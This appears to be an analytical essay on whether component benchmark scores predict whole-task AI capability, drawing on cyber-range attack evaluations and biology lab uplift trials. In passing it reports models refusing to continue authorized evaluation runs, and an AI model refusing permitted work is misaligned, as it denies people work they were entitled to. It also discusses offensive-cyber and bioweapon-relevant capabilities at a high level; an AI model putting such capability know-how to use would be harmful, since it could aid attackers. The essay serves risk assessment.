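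Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found the opposite error, in which scores for single questions overstate how well a model answers them together. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several unrelated ones in each prompt, so a mistake on one couldn't cause a mistake on the next. Claude Opus 5 still lost about 7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions when it received ten at once. If accuracy per step fell from 100% to 93%, the chance of finishing a chain of ten independent steps would fall to about 48%.

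The models seemed to reason too little about each question when given several at once. A question in a group of ten typically got less than a third of the reasoning it got when asked alone. Questions that had needed the most reasoning were affected most, and simple factual questions hardly at all. Benchmark scores for difficult steps may therefore be the least reliable guide to performance on a long task, at least when the model has to handle many steps in one response.

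A system can also complete a full task after failing tests of its parts. *Imaging-101* (2026) reports Claude Opus 4.6's results on scientific imaging problems, with separate scores for its plan and for the pieces of code it wrote. The model solved 8 of the 22 problems where its plan was right but its code failed the tests, and 3 of the 22 where both were wrong. These samples are small, but a plausible explanation is that in the full task the model could run its code, see an error message or a poor image, and try again.

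This is a problem for the argument that a system that fails a necessary step can't complete the whole task. The step was necessary, but the isolated test gave the model less chance to complete it than the full task did. Evaluators who want to show that a system can't do something should give it the same feedback and number of tries in the short test as in the full task.

### When component scores should predict the whole

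The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, comes close to the ideal case. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers measured the error rate on a random sample of moves to prepare for a run of a million steps. Every prompt contained the same strategy, and the researchers knew the position before each move and the correct answer, so a sampled move was the same problem as a move in the full run. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as they added disks.

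In less orderly tasks, evaluators first have to show that every route to the goal includes the steps they tested. They then need scores from states the system reaches by itself, with the history it would have built up by then. If several models share the task, evaluators need a separate score for each skill, as well as tests of the router and the handovers.

Evaluators must also know whether failures occur together, which they can learn from repeated runs, and the consequences of each failure. A failed try might waste a few seconds, erase all progress since the last save point, or make another try impossible.

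The computing budgets for the single steps and the complete run also have to match. AISI found that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first and that newer models benefit most from extra computation. If evaluators allow 2.5 million tokens for each of 32 steps, the steps can use up to 80 million in total. A complete run with a limit of 10 million could then fail even if the system has every skill it needs.

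Evaluators can rarely establish all of this in advance, but they can check a prediction on easier versions of a task, which the system completes often enough to measure. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed beforehand. If the observed rate at each checkpoint matches the product of the step scores, evaluators have some reason to use the same calculation for a harder version. If it doesn't, they can start looking for the cause at the first checkpoint where the two differ.

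## Isolated cyber tasks compared with cyber ranges

In cyber security, evaluators have tested the same models on both isolated tasks and whole simulated attacks, so it is possible to check how well one kind of score predicts the other. Most of the results come from AISI, which tests new models on its narrow suite of short tasks and on its cyber ranges.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed more than 85% of apprentice tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had similar scores. On expert tasks, AISI measured an average success rate of 73% for Mythos Preview over five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

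The model led more clearly on The Last Ones, finishing 3 of 10 runs, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each finished none of their 10.

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, but finished The Last Ones in only 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, the industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The May results list three finished runs of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5, not two.

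| Model | Expert tasks | The Last Ones: finished runs | The Last Ones: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 73% or 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 or 3 of 10 | about 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0 of 10 | 16 |

Mythos Preview rose from three finished runs to six because AISI tested a different checkpoint. The reason for GPT-5.5's extra run is less clear. AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder calls the OpenAI model in AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". The two expert scores for Mythos Preview may differ because the set of tasks changed or because AISI ran a new round of attempts.

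The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on expert tasks is too small to matter. The Decoder gives scores for four models, including 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and all four correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105. This suggests 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. With 21 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4 between tasks, each score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The 3-point gap between the two models and the 4-point gap between the two figures for Mythos Preview are both well within that. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is more likely to be real, especially as both models presumably attempted the same tasks.

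Ten runs of a range are also too few to distinguish similar models. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three finished runs versus six would occur about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, although its success on Cooling Tower makes this more likely. The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 is stronger. Its two checkpoints together finished 9 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 finished none of 10, a difference that would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

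The expert tasks and the range gave consistent results. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the other model on the expert tasks and finished the range slightly less often, but these differences were too small to show which model was better. Each did better than GPT-5.4 on both tests.

The range result would still have been hard to predict from the expert score. If Mythos Preview had a 73% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it would finish about one run in 24,000. To finish three runs in ten, it would need about a 96% chance on each step. Most steps in the range must therefore be easier than an expert task, or the model must get more chances to correct its mistakes. To make a useful prediction, an evaluator would have to match each step with short tasks of similar difficulty.

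The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but neither GPT-5.5 nor the April version of Mythos Preview got past the range's ordinary computer network.

Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. Some of the completed runs might have failed on a monitored network.

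### Open-weight models on both tests

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models with closed models released earlier. It measured the gap by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two release dates.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
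| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the narrow suite, so its average doesn't hide an obvious weakness at one level. But both open models did worse on the range than expected from their scores on the narrow suite. AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges.

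A gap measured in months is less precise than it sounds because it depends on when companies released their models. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a model that matches Opus 4.6 is "four months behind", while one that matches only Opus 4.5 is "nearly seven months behind".

The results of the two tests differ more seriously for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It got less far in the range than Sonnet 4.5, which AISI describes as behind the best cyber models of its time, although its narrow scores alone suggested it would do about as well as Opus 4.5.

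On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. From the narrow suite alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that an attacker can get the abilities of Opus 4.5 for about 2% of the price. A full run of the range cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help only if V4-Pro failed in different places each time, rather than always getting stuck at the same step because it lacked a skill. The estimates for the open models use their developers' advertised prices, and the real costs may differ because AISI ran the models through other providers.

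In the range, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step using slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, where it stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it stalled because it lacked cyber skill or long-range planning ability.

The distinction matters for an open-weight model because anyone can build a new scaffold for it. If GLM-5.2 loses track of a long plan, better memory or a second model acting as planner might get it further. If it lacks the skill for the twelfth step, a better planner wouldn't help, but another model with that skill might. Evaluators could investigate by starting GLM-5.2 at the twelfth step, in a network with the earlier steps already completed. Success would suggest that the task's length caused the stall. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, a fresh start of this kind brought a model's error rate back down.

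AISI relied on few ranges. It also made no special effort to elicit the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The underestimate could be larger on the range than on the short tasks if a long attack depends more on the scaffold.

The gap between open and closed models estimates how long defenders have before attackers can download abilities that only closed models now offer. It was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The narrow suite now gives the shorter, more cautious estimate, but neither estimate shows how long open models will take to match the large improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

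### Attacks with and without hints

A narrow suite and a range differ in many ways at once, including the software under attack, task length and token limit. AgentCyberRange, the open benchmark from Fudan University, offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the targets the same and varies only how much information the system is given.

The benchmark has two parts. In the website tasks, a system looks for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Of these flaws, 18 were not publicly known, 56 were public, and the researchers added 36 themselves. The network tasks use the eight simulated company networks. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts at each task. These are the average success rates without hints:

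| System | Website tasks | Network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, apart from a tie on the website tasks. But the website scores gave little indication that GPT-5.5 would succeed twice as often as Opus 4.7 on the networks. The lower positions are also unreliable. On the single-attempt measure, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.1 both beat Opus 4.7 on the networks. Opus 4.7 also refused to continue in 12 network runs, which Liu and colleagues excluded from its score.

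With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5's score on the website tasks rose from 16.1% to 33.0%, or from about 18 flaws found per attempt to about 36. Its score on the network tasks rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. These network percentages are consistent with a total of 41 targets, which would mean the hints added about six.

These hints make a task more like an isolated puzzle, where the solver knows that there is a flaw and roughly where it is. When GPT-5.5 had to search without them, its successes fell by about half on the website tasks and about a third on the network tasks. An evaluator who tested only with hints would have overestimated what the system could do alone.

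On the websites, the biggest gain for most systems came from learning which pages had flaws. Also learning the type of flaw added less and did not help consistently. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that took two interactions (such as clicking a link or submitting a form) to reach from the starting page, but only 11% of those that took six. On the networks, the intermediate hints, which included a map, gave several systems little benefit. These systems still had to work out which machines mattered and how to get from one to the next.

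The hints are more useful for measuring the difficulty of searching than the difficulty of combining steps, because even with every hint, a system in the network tasks has to move through the machines in a workable order. To measure the difficulty of combining steps separately, the researchers would have to start the system at each machine in turn and compare the results with complete runs. More than half of the network targets were still beyond GPT-5.5 with full hints, so searching was not its only problem.

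Liu and colleagues gave some of the tasks that every system had failed to PentestGPT-V2, an agent built specifically for testing network security. It failed them too, again because it did not search systematically for information that would have given it access to the next part of the network.

Results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 different website flaws over three attempts, but only 17 of them in more than one. On one of the networks, it failed to take over a machine with a standard tool in one attempt, then succeeded in another by writing its own tool.

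In the benchmark, systems often adapted when antivirus software removed their files, but they also repeatedly triggered decoy services and left warnings in the logs. AISI's early ranges could not penalise this weakness. In a real company, defenders might have noticed and cut the attack short.

The scores also depend on the step and time limits, and Liu and colleagues say that higher limits or better tools might raise the scores. The benchmark leaves out phishing, attacks on Windows domains (groups of centrally managed Windows machines) and attacks through a company's suppliers. Its automatic checks can miss partial progress or an attack that takes an unexpected route.

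### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder test after Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing a cyber range called Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately administered sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on the machines to detect and block attacks.

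A model starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no passwords for the network. It must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove this by recovering the stored form of the administrator's password. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models received only this objective. The designers had not planted a route to it.

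AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Solved runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

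With 12 successes in 12 runs, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate starts at about 74%. For GPT-6 Astra, it starts at about 72%. The success rates are therefore much more certain than those on The Last Ones, at least for this network under these conditions. Several of the conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company:

- AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user of the public versions could do.
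- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI responding to incidents.
- AISI turned off a set of Windows features that isolate sensitive data, including stored credentials, because they did not work well on the range's nested virtual machines.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
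- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside of the network.

Of these, the unintended foothold makes the result hardest to interpret. AISI meant the models to get through the outer machines first, so the runs don't show how often they could have. Repeating the test doesn't help, because every run used the same range. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite the disabled safeguards and the other weaknesses in the set-up, so these did not make the range easy for every capable model.

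Other features make the result hard to apply to other companies, but they don't clearly make the attack easier or harder. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations use cloud services to manage identities and security. It had no real users to deceive and no buildup of old systems, both of which can help attackers. The goal was only to recover one administrator's password, not to steal research or shut down a business, though the password might be enough to make either possible.

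AISI also notes that the models might have done better with a stronger scaffold, a larger budget or a human directing them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the test provides no direct evidence about uplift.

Constantin reports that AISI sees the results as support for OpenAI's assessment that both Astra models meet its Critical cyber threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra has had that rating since its launch in November. One of the two routes to the threshold involves new attack strategies against well-defended targets. Zero Energy provides good evidence that the models can devise a strategy when given only a goal, but weaker evidence about well-defended targets, because nobody was defending the network during the attack.

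### Order, timing and sudden jumps

When one model has scored much higher than another on difficult isolated tasks, it has usually also done better in cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 scored 23 points higher than Opus 4.7 on AISI's expert tasks and reached twice as many network targets in AgentCyberRange. DeepSeek V4-Pro is the clearest exception, because its isolated-task scores ranked it too high. Overestimating a model is the safer mistake when trying to rule out danger, but it could lead evaluators to spend effort on the wrong model when they are choosing which open-weight model to test most thoroughly.

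Isolated tasks have been less useful for predicting when a model will first complete a whole attack. AISI's trend in task length didn't predict when a model would finish The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. A new checkpoint of the same product can also change the results, as Mythos Preview's second set showed. Building ranges doesn't seem to make forecasting much easier. After the Zero Energy tests, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

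Part of the difficulty is that the chances of completing each step multiply over a run. With 32 equally hard and independent steps, a model that finishes 30% of runs has a 96.3% chance of completing each step, and one that finishes 60% has a 98.4% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that two-point difference with isolated tasks, an evaluator would need about 900 independent trials of each model. AISI's usual five attempts at each of 70 tasks give only 350, and attempts at the same task aren't independent. About 40 complete runs of each model would be enough. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but the calculation shows how an evaluator can use a range to detect a jump that a benchmark would probably miss.

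The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. On Irregular's short tasks, Astra scored between 1 and 15 points higher than Sol, with the largest gain in finding and exploiting flaws (100%, up from 85%). On Zero Energy, Sol solved no runs, while Astra solved every completed run. Someone who had seen only the short-task scores would have expected Astra to do better on Zero Energy, but by a smaller margin.

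Saturation hid much of the improvement. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder set of separate tasks, Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the highest category. These results were a clear sign of a jump but couldn't show whether Astra would complete a particular attack.

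Difficult benchmarks don't stay difficult for long. GPT-5.5 already solved 99% of AISI's practitioner tasks, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. Ranges can also become saturated. Even the first time AISI used Zero Energy, success rates didn't distinguish the two Astra models. However, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of the time and about two fifths of the money that GPT-6 Astra did, which matters for an attacker with a limited budget.

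Small token budgets also hide differences between models. On The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the newest ones improved steeply beyond a million tokens, so a test that stopped at a million would have made them look more alike. AISI's standard limit of 2.5 million tokens for a narrow task is about 3% of what GPT-6.2 Astra typically used to solve Zero Energy.

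## Biology benchmarks compared with laboratory work

In a cyber range, an AI system can attempt a whole attack by itself within a day or two. Biology has no close equivalent, because people still do most laboratory work by hand and one experiment can take a week. Evaluators have therefore relied mainly on written questions, and AI models now answer many of these better than specialists do. The few trials in working laboratories have found much smaller effects than those results would suggest.

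### Better than experts on paper

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). Each question, taken from the Virology Capabilities Test, lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one. This makes the test hard even for specialists, who averaged about 22%, so a model can outperform nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong.

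Scores like this one weakened the necessary-step argument for biology. Developers used to cite tests on which models did worse than experts as evidence that the models couldn't give novices expert help. As METR points out, models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer rule out much, but they also don't show that a novice could use the help.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied what novices can do with AI models. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, either with the internet alone or with several AI models as well. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, switching between the two conditions from one task to the next. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did a single long task under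 one condition. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the other three benchmarks that had expert scores. These comparisons may favor the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

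The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% alone, and novices with AI scored 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early, so this result is weak evidence that people and models work well together.

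AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone received the key scientific paper, so they may have needed less help finding information. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

None of these tasks involved handling a sample. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, diagnose problems, do the physical work and recover from failure.

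### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Participants with AI access could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available only in August, about two weeks before the end of the trial, so most of the AI-assisted work relied on older models.

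The main measure was completion of three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The confidence interval for the ratio between these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting completion by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

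The trial had low statistical power because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

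Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, it was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. But the researchers compared several tasks and used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit, so the result might not have been significant under a stricter analysis.

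After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that AI provides any benefit. A modest benefit is therefore likely, but the data don't rule out a small harm.

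If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent tasks, it would make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely (1.42^3). The model's estimate for the core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Uneven gains may partly explain the difference. AI helped most with cell culture, which more than half of people could do without it, and did not raise final success at cloning, which most people failed.

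The group with AI also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task are linked. If more people in one group start a task, that group will probably stay ahead at the next few steps too. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

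Even the main measure did not test the full chain. Participants could work on several tasks at once and try each as often as they liked. They had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production, but the researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so nobody had to use the product of their own cloning. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and its materials. The 5.2% and 6.6% are the shares of participants who completed three separate tasks in eight weeks. The share who could have carried out the whole project might be lower, because the result of each stage would have to be good enough for the next, but a real attacker might have much longer than eight weeks.

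### Forecasts and a smaller pilot

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median predictions for completing all three core tasks:

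| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Nearly everyone expected novices to do better than they did, and the virologists, who know the work best, overestimated them most. But the virologists' median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would raise completion by a factor of about 1.3, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, so their main mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI.

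The results lowered forecasters' estimates of real danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said they would raise their estimates to a median of 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people completed the tasks with AI and 5% without. They evidently considered the trial relevant to the risk, even though it covered only part of what an attacker would have to do.

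*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose results were more favourable to AI but much less certain. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who used the internet alone. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time.

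After a second attempt, the reported success rates were 80% with AI and 60% without. The 60% figure appears to be a mistake, since the group without AI had one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which is two out of five, or 40%. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither rate measures what people could have done without that help.

The pilot is more useful for its advice on designing trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that few people in the control group should be able to complete the task, because otherwise AI has little room to help. The Active Site trial met this condition but showed its drawback, since hardly anyone finished with AI either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, to show where AI helps. A trial divided this way provides more information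 about single skills but is less like a real attempt.

They also argue that such trials should collect detailed observations rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, want trials large enough to detect any uplift that matters. Detailed observations can explain how AI helps, but they can't show that the average uplift is too small to be dangerous.

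### Why the laboratory results fell short

Models that beat virologists on written benchmarks gave novices little help in the laboratory. One of several explanations researchers have offered is that experts write the benchmark questions. An expert's question already contains the relevant details in the right technical terms, and an expert reading the answer can tell whether it makes sense. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that scores on these benchmarks may better predict a model's usefulness to experts than to novices.

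Novices may also be bad at getting useful help from models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify the problem. In the computer-based study, the models often scored higher on their own than with users, which supports this explanation. But in the trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though more use may not mean better use. Everyone had only four hours of training with AI, and METR says other companies could take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

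Another explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people needed to see a technique. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, a ChatGPT model that could take in video and audio repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

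The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the people without AI managed it. Cloning was much harder, although an important part of it is done at a computer. The models often gave wrong advice about cloning. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but both groups chose the right materials at similar rates.

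### Wrong advice in the transcripts

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a later, closer study of the cloning task. Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, used the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what each person in the AI group had done. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose a suitable method and pick the right materials from a list. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been especially helpful at this step.

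Of the 60 people who requested materials, only 29 could have succeeded on their final attempt, because 27 used the wrong materials and four used the right materials with the wrong method. The original analysis had suggested that most people failed at the laboratory bench, since 56 had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task. However, many people had also requested wrong materials and, according to the notebooks, often used them.

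| Stage reached by the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials or method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Completed the cloning task | 12 |

The laboratory success rate was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 21% that the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as the highest plausible figure. People who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so those who did not find one might have done worse even with the right materials.

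These counts are good evidence that planning mistakes stopped many people before their manual skills could affect the outcome. They're weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed to those mistakes, because they cover only the AI group and can't show whether people who relied on search engines chose better. A participant could also have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed.

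The researchers also found that, on the same problems, models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and handle poorly written requests much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because a novice is unlikely to write a good request. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that trials with newer models could find more uplift. However, their evidence is about the quality of advice, and nobody tried the new advice in the laboratory.

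### How hard the practical skills are to learn

Even with perfect advice, someone still has to do the laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider the skill needed for complex procedures one of the main barriers between novices and biological weapons. A group of SecureBio scientists warns against relying on that barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to describe skills of very different difficulty.

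They rank these skills by difficulty. They think a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Learning to follow a long procedure correctly and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but they think the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection.

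Their evidence is that many people learn these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and around 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. But most of these people had teachers, equipment and colleagues. Their success shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but not that someone can learn it alone and in secret.

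The Active Site trial comes closer to testing that claim, and it gives some support to both sides. Most participants learned cell culture without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues. Very few completed all three core tasks, though the transcripts suggest that bad planning was partly responsible. More than half of those with a workable plan for cloning still failed. Lack of practical skill therefore seems to have been a substantial obstacle over the eight weeks, but many novices overcame it for at least one task.

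The dispute also affects what evaluators should test. If the missing knowledge is the kind that experts could write down but rarely do, a better model might supply it. Jia and colleagues distinguish this from physical skill, which people have to practise, and from knowledge spread across a team. A written benchmark can test the first kind, but evaluators have to watch people work to test the other two.

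### Tests closer to a whole workflow

Some newer evaluations ask for a complete plan without testing whether it works. The company Reflection ran a small trial of its language model Beam in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the trial didn't measure laboratory skill, access to equipment or whether the plans would work in practice. It also compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. That comparison helps show whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from existing models, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet provides.

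The scoring also shows how hard it is to grade a chain of steps on paper. Reflection gave 80% of the weight to 14 features that a good plan should have, and 20% to how far the plan got through the required stages. A plan that earned 90% of the points for features but broke down a quarter of the way through the stages would score 77 out of 100, even though it would fail in a laboratory.

The Anthropic studies that Anterola and colleagues call expert uplift trials have a similar limit. On raw scores for the participants' protocols, uplift was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Chance differences between participants could easily have moved the Opus 4.5 result by the 0.03 that separated it from the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues consider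 these trials the most relevant evidence available about biological risk, but nobody outside the company can replicate them. Across the published evidence, they find that AI gives people a large advantage in finding information and a small, uncertain one in carrying out the whole chain of work.

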